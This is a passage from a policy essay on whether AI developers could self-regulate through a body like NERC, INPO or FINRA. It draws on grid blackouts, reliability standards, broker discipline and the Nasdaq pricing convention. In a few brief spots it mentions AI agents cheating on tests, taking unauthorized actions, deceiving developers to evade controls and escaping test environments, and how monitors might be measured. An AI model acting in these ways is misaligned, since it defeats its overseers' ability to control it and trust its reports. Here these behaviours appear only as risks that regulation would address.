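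But the count of 44 doesn't account for how many tasks agents performed, so nobody can tell whether a company with ten incidents is careless or just has its agents do more tasks. The list also includes only incidents that someone finds and discloses, so a company that investigates its agents and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. In 1989, INPO objected for the same reason to an NRC plan to judge plants by the equipment failures they reported, which would have penalized the most conscientious plants.

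A legal duty to report could reduce this bias, but the existing duties leave out too much. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition mostly covers events that kill or injure someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The definition excludes many near misses, which are the most important events for a safety indicator to count. The state's annual summaries will also be anonymous, so nobody could use them to compare companies.

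### What developers could adopt now

A cheating rate could be the first common indicator. Developers would agree on what counts as cheating, and an outside tester would run scenarios the developers hadn't seen and replace them often. SAFA already plans to write benchmarks, so this would fit its work.

Developers could also measure how many unauthorized actions the agents they use internally take per 100,000 tasks. A company with poor monitoring would report the fewest, so each company should also publish the share of its agents' work that it monitors and the share of deliberately planted violations that its monitors catch. These two figures would be roughly equivalent to safety system availability at a reactor. CAISI could check the data, as the NRC's inspectors check data from reactors.

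The count should leave out decisions by staff to stop an agent, pause a training run or withdraw a model. These are the equivalent of manual scrams, and engineers should not hesitate to make them for fear of worsening the company's figures.

These measures would reveal little about the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. There may not be regular small accidents to count, and one success could be a catastrophe. Developers would have to rely on tests of their safeguards and on inspectors. INPO also relied mostly on inspectors, because it had found that a plant's figures could lag behind its real condition by months or even years.

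## How grid reliability standards went from voluntary to mandatory

INPO has stayed voluntary for almost half a century. NERC, which writes the electric grid's reliability rules, also began as a voluntary body, but Congress made its rules legally binding after the worst blackout in North American history.

Utilities founded NERC in June 1968, as the National Electric Reliability Council, in response to a 1965 blackout. On November 9 of that year, a safety device near Niagara Falls disconnected a transmission line that was carrying less power than it could safely handle. The power shifted to neighboring lines, which overloaded and disconnected in turn. Some 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost electricity, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 2*. According to a NERC timeline, the industry kept guides for planning and operating the grid, which utilities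 followed voluntarily. After a 1977 blackout in New York City, Congress allowed the federal government to propose reliability standards, but only voluntary ones, and the government never proposed any.

Voluntary rules suited an industry of monopolies. Each utility had its own territory, and state regulators usually let it charge customers for spare capacity and maintenance, so a careful utility didn't lose business to a careless one. Utilities also had a reason to watch their neighbors, because one utility's mistake could cause blackouts for several others.

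In the 1990s Congress and FERC opened the transmission network to competing sellers of electricity. Traders began sending more power over long distances, often on lines that utilities had built mainly to help one another in emergencies. A company that spent more on reliability now had higher costs than its rivals, while everyone on the grid shared the benefit.

After large outages in the West in 1996, a panel commissioned by NERC recommended mandatory rules under federal oversight. Many western utilities later signed contracts that let their regional body fine them for breaking certain rules. A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2001–02 would have let NERC submit its existing standards to FERC, which could have made them mandatory, but the bill didn't pass.

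### August 14, 2003

The 2003 blackout started in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute. Just after 1:30 p.m., a FirstEnergy power plant near Cleveland shut down, which left the area more dependent on power from elsewhere. At 2:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The operators didn't notice, because they would also have received no alarms if the grid had been healthy.

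Power lines heat up and sag as they carry more current. At 3:05 a major line carrying less than half of its rated load sagged into a tree that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and disconnected. Two more major lines touched trees and disconnected at 3:32 and 3:41. People outside the company phoned to ask about odd readings, but the operators had no alarms and thought their system was fine.

A second organization, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have caught the problem. It coordinated reliability across the region, using software that estimated the state of the grid every few minutes. But that day an analyst had turned off the automatic updates to fix an error and forgot to turn them back on.

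With three major lines gone, power moved to smaller lines around Akron, which began to fail too. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, but nobody did so. Shortly before 4:06 another major line disconnected, and the failure spread out of Ohio faster than any operator could respond. By 4:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down, and about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power. NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS* put the damage at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

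The task force found violations of four of NERC's voluntary policies:

- **Policy 2, on transmission:** FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line.
- **Policy 5, on emergencies:** FirstEnergy did not warn its neighbors, and did not use its analysis tools to check what would happen if it lost another line.
- **Policy 8, on staff:** FirstEnergy had not trained its operators well enough to handle an emergency.
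- **Policy 9, on regional coordinators:** MISO used out-of-date information and did not warn other coordinators. MISO and PJM, the grid operator to its east, also had no joint procedure for trouble near their shared border.

Soon after the 2003 blackout, NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told ENR, "Either somebody broke the rules or we don't have the right rules in place" (*Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*). Both turned out to be true, since FirstEnergy and MISO had broken several rules and NERC had no clear standard on trimming trees near power lines. NERC couldn't fine anyone for either problem.

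NERC's investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, found that the violations contributed directly to the start of the cascade. Tree contacts and operators who were poorly trained or couldn't see what was happening on the grid had also contributed to the blackouts of 1965 and 1996. The industry had known these lessons for years, but nobody could force utilities to act on them.

### Turning policies into law

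In April 2004 the task force recommended mandatory standards with penalties, but Congress took another 16 months to require them. The reliability provisions were part of a large energy bill that had stalled in the Senate in November 2003, mainly over whether to protect the makers of a gasoline additive from lawsuits. They became law in August 2005 as Section 215 of the Federal Power Act.

FERC certified NERC under the new law in July 2006, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007). FERC's regulations, in the eCFR, make the standards binding outside Alaska and Hawaii, even on city-owned utilities and cooperatives, most of which FERC doesn't otherwise regulate.

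Under Section 215, FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to submit one on a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself. If it rejects NERC's draft, it has to explain why and wait for another. Section 215 also doesn't let FERC or NERC order a company to build a power plant or a transmission line, so NERC can regulate how companies run the grid but can't guarantee that it has enough capacity.

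NERC turned its old policies into 107 proposed standards. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them in Order 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*, but required significant improvements to 56 of the 83. Engineers had written the old policies for colleagues who already agreed with them, and often left it unclear who had to do what. FERC made the flawed standards binding first and had NERC fix them later, rather than waiting for better drafts. Compliance became a legal requirement on June 18, 2007, according to Certrec's *A Primer on NERC 693*.

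FERC has no authority in Canada, so each province had to adopt the standards under its own law. Ontario had made reliability rules mandatory in 2002, but they couldn't protect it from a failure in Ohio. Québec's utility followed NERC's standards voluntarily until the province passed a law in 2006, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*. In Nova Scotia, the provincial energy board approves each NERC standard, and a regional body that works with NERC checks compliance. The province recently created a separate grid operator, and in April 2026 NERC's board approved an amendment that would add it to the arrangement. Mandatory standards can therefore apply across a border without a treaty, but each government has to agree to them.

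### One standard, from request to penalty

A current example is the standard on the physical security of substations, the sites where transmission lines meet. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) describes the standard's history. In December 2022, after reported attacks on substations rose, FERC ordered NERC to review its existing rules. NERC's staff found that utilities used inconsistent methods to decide which substations were critical. A team of industry experts then drafted a revision, which NERC posted for comment and a vote.

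NERC's voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers, small customers and government bodies. A ballot counts only if at least three-quarters of the companies and agencies that signed up for it take part, and a standard needs two-thirds approval. The segments vote a little like states in a federation:

approval = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀a₁₀) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

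Here a is the number of yes votes in a segment divided by its total yes and no votes. The weight w is 1 if at least ten members of the segment vote yes or no, and falls by a tenth for each voter short of ten. Suppose that only two segments vote. If 90 of 100 transmission owners say yes but only 3 of 10 large customers do, approval is (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 60 percent. The standard fails, even though 93 of the 110 voters supported it. The weighting stops the largest segment from outvoting the others through numbers alone.

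The first draft of the substation standard got 11.67 percent approval in July 2024. The team revised it three times, and approval rose to 47.37 percent, then 57.27 percent, then 79.21 percent in May 2026. Some utilities complained about the cost. The new standard would require a company that had found no critical substations to check again every three years instead of every five, and the team kept that rule. NERC's staff put the standard on the board's agenda for adoption on June 17, 2026, three and a half years after FERC's order. If the board adopted it, the standard would still need FERC's approval.

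Once a standard takes effect, six regional bodies do most of the enforcement under NERC's supervision. They audit companies, and companies also report their own violations. If a regional body proposes a penalty, NERC reviews it and files it with FERC, which can change it. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the maximum penalty to about $1.58 million per violation per day.

The best-known case began in February 2008, when an engineer for Florida Power & Light disabled two layers of protection while troubleshooting a switch at a Miami substation. A short circuit then caused a blackout across much of southern Florida. In 2009 the company agreed to pay $25 million, including $5 million that it would spend on improving reliability. The total was about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, so the public finding against the company mattered more than the money.

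### Did mandatory standards make the grid more reliable?

In the 23 years since the 2003 blackout, North America hasn't had another as large. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the law making reliability standards mandatory prevented one, because 38 years passed between the great northeastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003, mostly under voluntary rules.

Serious failures have also occurred under the mandatory standards. In September 2011 a technician in Arizona missed a step while working on equipment, a major line disconnected, and about 2.7 million customers in the Southwest and Mexico lost power. As in 2003, operators didn't know enough about what was happening on neighboring systems.

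The Texas outages of February 2021 were much deadlier. A long freeze disabled power plants and the natural gas wells and pipelines that supplied many of them. The state's grid operator had to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

A freeze caused widespread outages in Texas in February 2011. FERC and NERC investigated together and recommended that power plants prepare better for winter. NERC had the legal power to propose a binding standard but relied on voluntary guidelines for most of the next decade. The first mandatory cold-weather requirements took effect in April 2023, two years after the disastrous Texas freeze of 2021.

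NERC then had trouble agreeing on the details. In June 2024 FERC approved a stronger standard and told NERC to tighten it further, in *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP–012–2 and Directing Modification* (2024). According to NERC, the revised version got only 44.54 percent support in its latest ballot, two points more than in the previous one.

Some evidence suggests that plants now cope better with cold. After a severe winter storm hit two-thirds of the continent in early 2026, NERC's president, Jim Robb, congratulated the industry on its improved performance. Robb is not a neutral judge, and Texas had also passed its own winter rules after 2021, so NERC can't take full credit. But the Texas case shows that a body with the power to make binding rules may still leave a known danger to voluntary guidelines.

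### When the industry votes no

FERC can order a standard but can't write one, and NERC's members can vote down every draft, which could let the industry block its regulator indefinitely. Section 321 of NERC's rules gives its board, whose trustees are independent of the companies, a reserve power for this situation.

The board first used the power in August 2024, to resolve a dispute over a standard for solar farms, wind farms and batteries. These plants connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters. Some inverters disconnect when they detect a brief disturbance, so a small fault can suddenly remove a lot of power from the grid. FERC had ordered standards for these plants in October 2023. One would require them to stay connected during such faults, or "ride through" them, and was due by November 4, 2024. NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* describes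 the risk as critical and growing rapidly, yet the draft standard had failed several ballots. After the board stepped in, NERC met the deadline. FERC proposed to approve the standard that December, in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2024), and gave final approval in July 2025.

The board used Section 321 again in early 2025, this time to send the cold-weather standard to FERC without the two-thirds vote. FERC approved it that September. Two uses in less than a year suggest that the ballot process was not working well.

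The three standards that went to the board in June 2026 show how much the pace varies:

| Subject | What started the work | First ballot | Latest ballot reported | Time from start to board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting sudden losses of solar and other inverter-based power** | NERC report, November 2020 | 32%, September 2023 | 91%, January 2026 | 5 years 7 months |
| **Substation security** | FERC order, December 2022 | 12%, July 2024 | 79%, May 2026 | 3 years 6 months |
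| **Monitoring networks for intruders** | FERC order, June 2025 | 84%, January 2026 | 87%, March 2026 | 1 year |

The network standard had two advantages. FERC had set a September 2026 deadline for it, and it only extended an existing rule to more equipment, whereas the other two standards required companies to agree on new definitions or methods.

*Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* (Henry) traces NERC's current reform of its standards process to the difficulties with the inverter and winter standards. A task force began work in 2025, and the board accepted its recommendations in February 2026. Under these, NERC would collect comments earlier and use ballots mainly to confirm agreement at the end. It would also merge some voting segments and abolish the committee that now manages standards. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*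 (Mitchell, 2026) adds that NERC would set its priorities twice a year and have a faster route for urgent projects. NERC is also exploring whether AI could write the first draft of a standard.

NERC plans to bring the new rules to its board in spring 2027, more than two years after it set up the task force. Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because the law requires public notice, a chance to comment and a balance of interests. Companies that must follow a rule also know things about their equipment that the rule's writers may not.

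### AI data centers join the grid's rulebook

NERC's newest problem comes from the AI industry. A large data center may switch to its backup power when it detects a dip in voltage. If many do so at once, the grid suddenly has far more power than it needs, which can destabilize it. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected while drawing 3.8 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that it was the largest such event in PJM's history.

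NERC had been studying similar events since 2022. On May 4, 2026, it issued its highest level of alert, which urged grid companies to take seven actions and gave them until August 3 to report back. The alert couldn't compel anyone to act. NERC sent it to grid companies because data centers weren't yet subject to its standards.

NERC started work on binding standards in March. In July, FERC issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which ordered NERC to submit them by December 31. NERC was already aiming for that date, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines", as quoted in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). The standards passed their final ballot in October, according to Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026).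 NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November.

NERC gained some of this speed by postponing the difficult ride-through requirements, which would address what happened in Virginia. Its June plan left them for a second phase and covered matters such as sharing data, studying new connections and responding to operators' instructions. PJM was considering its own ride-through rules in August and sent FERC a separate proposal in November, as Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports.

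The rules also became narrower. NERC's April draft would have covered data centers that use at least 20 megawatts, but in October the threshold was 50 megawatts, as Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Raising the threshold may be reasonable, since the largest sites cause the largest disturbances, but a group of 30-megawatt sites that disconnect together could still cause trouble.

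AI companies will therefore get some direct experience of a supervised SRO. A Google employee already sits on NERC's technical committee, in a seat for large electricity customers. But these standards cover only how a data center behaves as a user of electricity, so an AI company could comply with all of them while training a dangerous model.

### What AI developers could take from NERC

SAFA would start without legal authority, as NERC did, but NERC's history shows that this can change. FERC could act within a year of certifying NERC because the industry already had a body, a staff and a set of policies. SAFA could save a future regulator time in the same way, especially if it avoided the vagueness of NERC's early policies. Each of its standards should state who must do what, by when, and how an auditor would check.

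SAFA also wouldn't have to wait for Congress before imposing penalties. The western utilities' contracts show that competitors can agree to fines while standards are still legally voluntary. But those contracts covered only some rules in one region and did not bind FirstEnergy.

Supporters of a binding system for AI should have a bill ready before they expect it to pass. After the blackout, Congress had several years of proposals for grid reliability to draw on, and it still took two years to pass a law. An AI accident could lead to a much faster and cruder law if nobody has worked out the details beforehand.

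NERC's voting system would be risky in a small industry. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each had one vote and a standard needed two-thirds of the votes to pass, any three could block it. Like NERC, SAFA could give votes to other groups, such as business customers and independent researchers, and let an independent board override a failed ballot.

The pace of standard-setting is the hardest part of NERC's model to apply to AI. Even the one-year process behind NERC's standard would be slow, because an AI developer can release several models in that time. Binding standards would work better for duties that change slowly, such as testing a model before release, reporting incidents and giving auditors access. SAFA's technical staff could update the content of the tests without a vote each time.

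For sudden dangers, NERC's alerts may be more useful than its standards. If one developer found a new way for agents to escape a test environment, SAFA could send every member a list of recommended fixes. Members could refuse to make the fixes, but they would have to reply in writing within days either way.

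## How FINRA polices brokers and who controls it

FINRA can put a firm out of business by expelling it, because firms must register with FINRA to do securities business with the public. By contrast, a utility that breaks NERC's rules may have to pay a fine, but it stays in business because its customers still need electricity. INPO can embarrass a nuclear operator but can't close its plant.

### From the entrance exam to expulsion

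Before a new firm opens, it has to meet FINRA's membership criteria and register with the SEC and state regulators, and its brokers have to pass exams. In 2025 FINRA administered more than 322,000 exams, including some it runs for other regulators.

After that, FINRA watches the firm. It carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, choosing firms by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific concern. It also reviewed about 15,000 complaints from investors and screened an average of 885 billion market events a day for signs of manipulation. A disciplinary case then goes through several stages:

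1. FINRA's staff investigate. They close many cases with no action or an informal one.
2. The firm or broker can settle by signing a letter that accepts a penalty and gives up the right to a hearing.
3. If they don't settle, a hearing panel decides the case. A FINRA hearing officer normally leads it, and the other panelists usually come from the industry.
4. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry and also maintains the guidelines on penalties.
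5. A firm or broker that loses there can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

At the end of this process, FINRA can fine or suspend a firm or broker, bar a person from the industry, or expel a firm. It recently expelled Reid & Rudiger and barred its two cofounders for churning, which means trading excessively in customers' accounts to earn commissions (FINRA, *News Releases & Statements*).

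The table shows how often FINRA uses its main penalties. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 from its annual report.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People barred** | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| **People suspended** | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| **Firms expelled** | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
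| **Restitution ordered (millions)** | $25.2 | $47.0 | $26.2 | $7.5 | $24.0 | $17.1 |

Over the six years, FINRA barred 1,289 people and expelled 20 firms. A bar removes the person responsible while letting innocent colleagues keep their jobs and customers keep their accounts at the firm. FINRA can therefore use bars routinely, with expulsion serving mostly as a threat.

FINRA also ordered $77.6 million in fines in 2025, including $3.4 million in profits that offenders had to give up. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA sets its operating budget on the assumption that it will impose no fines, and it doesn't base anyone's pay on them. It can spend the money only on certain purposes, such as technology, training and investor education. These rules remove a temptation to fine firms just to raise revenue.

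FINRA can afford this restraint. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects $1.62 billion in revenue and $1.46 billion in spending, and FINRA recently returned $150 million in fees to its members. Its staff fell from about 4,200 to about 3,700 during 2025, partly through voluntary buyouts.

FINRA is also bringing fewer cases. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. By the law firm's count, fines rose, but they would have fallen by 15 percent without a single $26 million penalty against Robinhood Securities, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Brian Rubin, who worked on the analysis, suggested that a strong stock market and fewer brokerage firms had reduced the caseload, and that FINRA now prefers to resolve problems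 with firms informally. The figures are also consistent with softer enforcement.

Small firms complain that they bear too much of the enforcement that remains. In InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire*, a FINRA spokesperson denied that formal actions against small firms had risen by 90 percent since 2020 but acknowledged "a far more modest increase". Small firms may break more rules because they can't afford large compliance departments.

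### The shotgun behind the door

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, because Congress did not originally want the SEC to run the securities industry day to day. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later that decade, said government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded and ready, in the hope of never having to use it.

Many brokers traded outside the exchanges, in the over-the-counter market, where dealers buy and sell directly with one another and with customers. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to them, and the next year the industry formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's main predecessor.

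In 1975, after experience showed that the industry's bodies were missing problems, Congress gave the SEC much more control over them. The Cato Institute describes this shift as the "federalization" of self-regulation. More rules and disciplinary decisions now needed the SEC's approval or were open to its review. The SEC could also rewrite an SRO's rules itself, and it used informal pressure to get changes it wanted.

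### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

The SEC had held these powers for almost two decades when two academics noticed something unusual on Nasdaq, the electronic stock market that the NASD both owned and regulated. Nasdaq relied on market makers, dealers who post a "bid" price at which they will buy a stock and a higher "ask" price at which they will sell it. The gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread, which ordinary investors pay and dealers profit from.

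Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the spread on a busy stock could be as narrow as 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded stocks and found that in 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every price is an even eighth, the narrowest possible spread is 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a 12.5-cent spread.

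Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or other factors that normally affect spreads. Their paper raised the question of whether dealers were colluding, and newspapers reported it on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27 dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) used individual dealers' quotes to show that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed together.

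One innocent explanation for the missing quotes may explain why dealers had little reason to compete on price, but not why they all started using odd eighths the day the story was in the papers. Brokers often sent orders to a favored dealer, who only had to match the best price on the screen, so a dealer who offered a better price might not win much business. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that this practice, combined with the economic characteristics of each stock, accounts for the missing quotes.

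The SEC opened an investigation that fall and listened to thousands of hours of recorded calls between traders. In 1996 it reported that dealers had widely followed a pricing convention, and that some had harassed or refused to trade with dealers who broke it. Senior traders had taught the convention to junior ones as the "professional" way to trade, according to the SEC's appendix. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, who didn't need one because everyone knew what the others expected.

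The NASD had known about the convention since at least 1990 and had not properly investigated it. It had also been lax in enforcing rules that required dealers to honor their posted prices and report trades on time. It failed to act because its member firms had so much control over it. The NASD's bylaws guaranteed them a majority on its board, and committees of members handled most of the disciplinary cases. In each district, a single committee decided which firms to charge, judged the cases and voted on new applicants. Market makers dominated the committee that shaped trading rules. Some smaller firms alleged that the NASD had disciplined them for trading practices that the big dealers disliked.

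The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and more enforcement staff. The SEC also accepted some responsibility, since supervising the NASD was its job. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) explain that new trading rules, starting in January 1997, brought prices that dealers had posted on private electronic networks into Nasdaq's public quotes.

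Even without a secret deal, AI developers could likewise all settle into a convenient habit, such as not testing the models they use only internally, and come to think of it as normal professional practice. SAFA's staff might know and do nothing, especially if they had come from the same companies. Christie and Schultz could expose the Nasdaq convention because the dealers' quotes were available to researchers. But nobody outside an AI company can see how it tests its models unless the company allows it, so SAFA would need to publish enough data for outsiders to notice a suspicious pattern.

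### Who controls FINRA now

The NASD had started to change before the SEC published its findings. In 1995 a committee led by former Senator Warren Rudman recommended that people from outside the industry hold at least half the seats on the NASD's board, and by the time the SEC reported, outsiders held a majority. The NASD also put regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries, but the SEC faulted its oversight of Nasdaq again in 2005. Between 2000 and 2006 the NASD sold its stake in Nasdaq, which removed the source of the conflict of interest and gave the NASD a large financial reserve. In 2007 it combined with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms to form FINRA.

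FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors by 12 to 10. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, mid-size firms one and large firms three, so the biggest firms can't take all the industry's seats. Even if the industry governors vote together, they can't carry a decision without support from other governors. But the public governors have to rely on staff and member firms for much of what they know about the business, which can make their majority weaker than it looks.

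Cato thinks the government now has too large a role, and that the SEC has gone from holding its power in reserve to "standing in the room". It accepts that some of this was justified, because expulsion from FINRA can destroy a business, and courts want public officials to have the final say over that kind of power. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA, for example, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. But each extra layer of approval makes the private body slower and more like the agency it was supposed to improve on.

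Cato therefore proposes several small bodies for AI instead of one large one. A private evaluator of cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and an evaluator of biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators. The government would keep the power to block a release or impose a penalty.

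Reserving the harshest decisions for government is sensible, and Thomas's July design does much the same. Splitting up the evaluators is harder to defend. One frontier model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer would face several evaluators, and they would all have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. Some dangers, such as an agent escaping its test environment, could also fall outside every evaluator's remit.

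Cato's history also supports a different conclusion. The SEC gained power because self-regulation kept failing, and the Nasdaq dealers kept their convention going even though the SEC already had the authority to intervene. Hammond complains that the SEC defers to FINRA too readily, which is hard to reconcile with the view that FINRA is an arm of the state. Cato and Hammond can both be right, since an agency may have sweeping legal powers and use them mostly to approve what the SRO sends it. An AI supervisor would need the staff and the will to check the SRO's work, as well as the power to overrule it.

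### Brokers who offend again

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary and employment histories in a free database called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used it to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Misconduct included regulatory and criminal offenses and customer disputes resolved in the customer's favor. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. Roughly a third of the advisers with a record had offended more than once.

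About half of the advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, but Egan and colleagues found that 44 percent of those who do find work in the industry again within a year. These figures imply that roughly seven in ten offenders are still in the industry about a year later. Those who are rehired tend to join firms that employ more people with misconduct records and are less likely to fire them for further misconduct. Past offenders are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

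A settled dispute doesn't always mean the adviser did something wrong, since a firm may pay a customer to avoid a costly fight. But the results were similar when Egan and colleagues counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorized trading. The study can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, but it does show that most offenders stay in the industry even though FINRA has the power to end their careers.

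Anyone can look up an adviser's record for free, yet firms with bad records survive. Egan and colleagues suggest that many customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct is more common at firms that serve ordinary investors, and in counties with older and less educated populations. Published safety records might work better for AI, because the banks and government departments that buy it have the resources to study a developer's history. The records would be less useful to people who download a chatbot onto their phones.

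### Misconduct and catastrophe

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, doubts that a body like FINRA could be the main regulator of AI. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), published by the progressive Roosevelt Institute, he argues that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins objects in *Fear Itself* (2026) that AI companies are raising the alarm about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

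The 2008 financial crisis supports Steele's view. FINRA's main job is to stop brokers from mistreating customers and manipulating markets. The crisis came largely from reckless mortgage lending and from banks that had borrowed too much, and a rulebook for brokers could not have prevented it. *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law review article written after the crisis, advocates a new kind of self-regulation that would make the financial industry responsible for protecting the public from financial crises. This implies that FINRA does not already do so. The AI proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks, so they would give an SRO a job that FINRA was never designed to do.

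William Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, defends the model in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*. He points out that President Franklin Roosevelt rejected calls to nationalize the banks and chose supervised self-regulation for the securities markets instead. He credits that choice with helping American capital markets outperform Europe's. He thinks AI companies that had to write rules together would check one another's excesses, and he wants legal safeguards to stop them from forming a cartel.

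This partly answers Steele, because Gruver's SRO would also have a federal supervisor. But American and European markets differ in many other ways, so their relative success is weak evidence about FINRA. Gruver also predicts that nobody would use an AI product from outside the SRO, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. Investors use FINRA's members because the law keeps other firms out. Few investors seem to check BrokerCheck, so they probably would not avoid non-members on their own.

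### Six members and no license

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have six. FINRA loses little income when it expels a small firm, but an AI body funded equally by six developers would lose a sixth of its income by expelling one. A reserve like FINRA's, which aims to cover at least a year of spending, would make the body harder to intimidate.

A small membership also makes cases harder to judge fairly. FINRA sets penalties partly by looking at recent settlements in similar cases, and it has hundreds to choose from. An AI body might go years without two similar cases. FINRA can also find panelists who don't compete closely with the accused firm. With six frontier developers, any panelist from another developer would be a direct rival, so the panels would need retired engineers, academics or professional judges.

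The rules for AI would also differ from FINRA's. Brokers have been churning accounts for generations, and an examiner can detect it by comparing the trades and commissions with the size of the account, without predicting whether a stock will go up. Someone examining a new AI model would have to predict what it might do in situations that nobody has tested. FINRA's methods would suit enforcing more ordinary duties, such as running promised tests, reporting incidents on time and not misleading auditors, because a panel can decide whether a developer hid a test result without knowing how dangerous the model is.

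The biggest difference is that no developer needs a license to train or sell a frontier model in the United States, so SAFA would have no license to revoke. Congress could create one, but revoking a whole company's license would be difficult. An expelled broker's customers can move to one of thousands of other firms. A frontier developer would know that businesses and government agencies that had built their systems around its models could not switch so easily.

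FINRA's practice of barring people more often than firms may be the better precedent. If safety officers needed a license to approve a release, as Thomas suggests, an AI body could suspend an officer who signed off on a test that never took place. A public register could stop that person from doing the same job at a rival the next month. Discipline of financial advisers often fails because they can make that kind of move. The power to suspend would need safeguards, because a company might try to use it against an employee who had reported a safety problem. It would also need to cover the executives who overrule safety officers, or companies would hire officers willing to take the blame.

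## The government threat behind self-regulation

The threat of government regulation, which William O. Douglas compared to a loaded shotgun, can discipline an industry only if the industry thinks the government might carry it out. The government can also support self-regulation more directly by enforcing rules that companies have written for themselves.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed this second idea, enforced self-regulation, in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A company writes safety rules that fit its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff check that it follows the rules, and they must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. Breaking an approved rule is illegal, even though the company wrote the rule. An industry body can also write the rules, as NERC does for the grid.

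Ayres and Braithwaite wanted penalties to escalate. A regulator would start with persuasion, because it takes few resources and often works, and then move up to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a license. If the company began to cooperate, the regulator would ease off. Without the middle steps, the regulator would usually have to rely on persuasion, because nobody would believe a threat to close a large company over a small breach.

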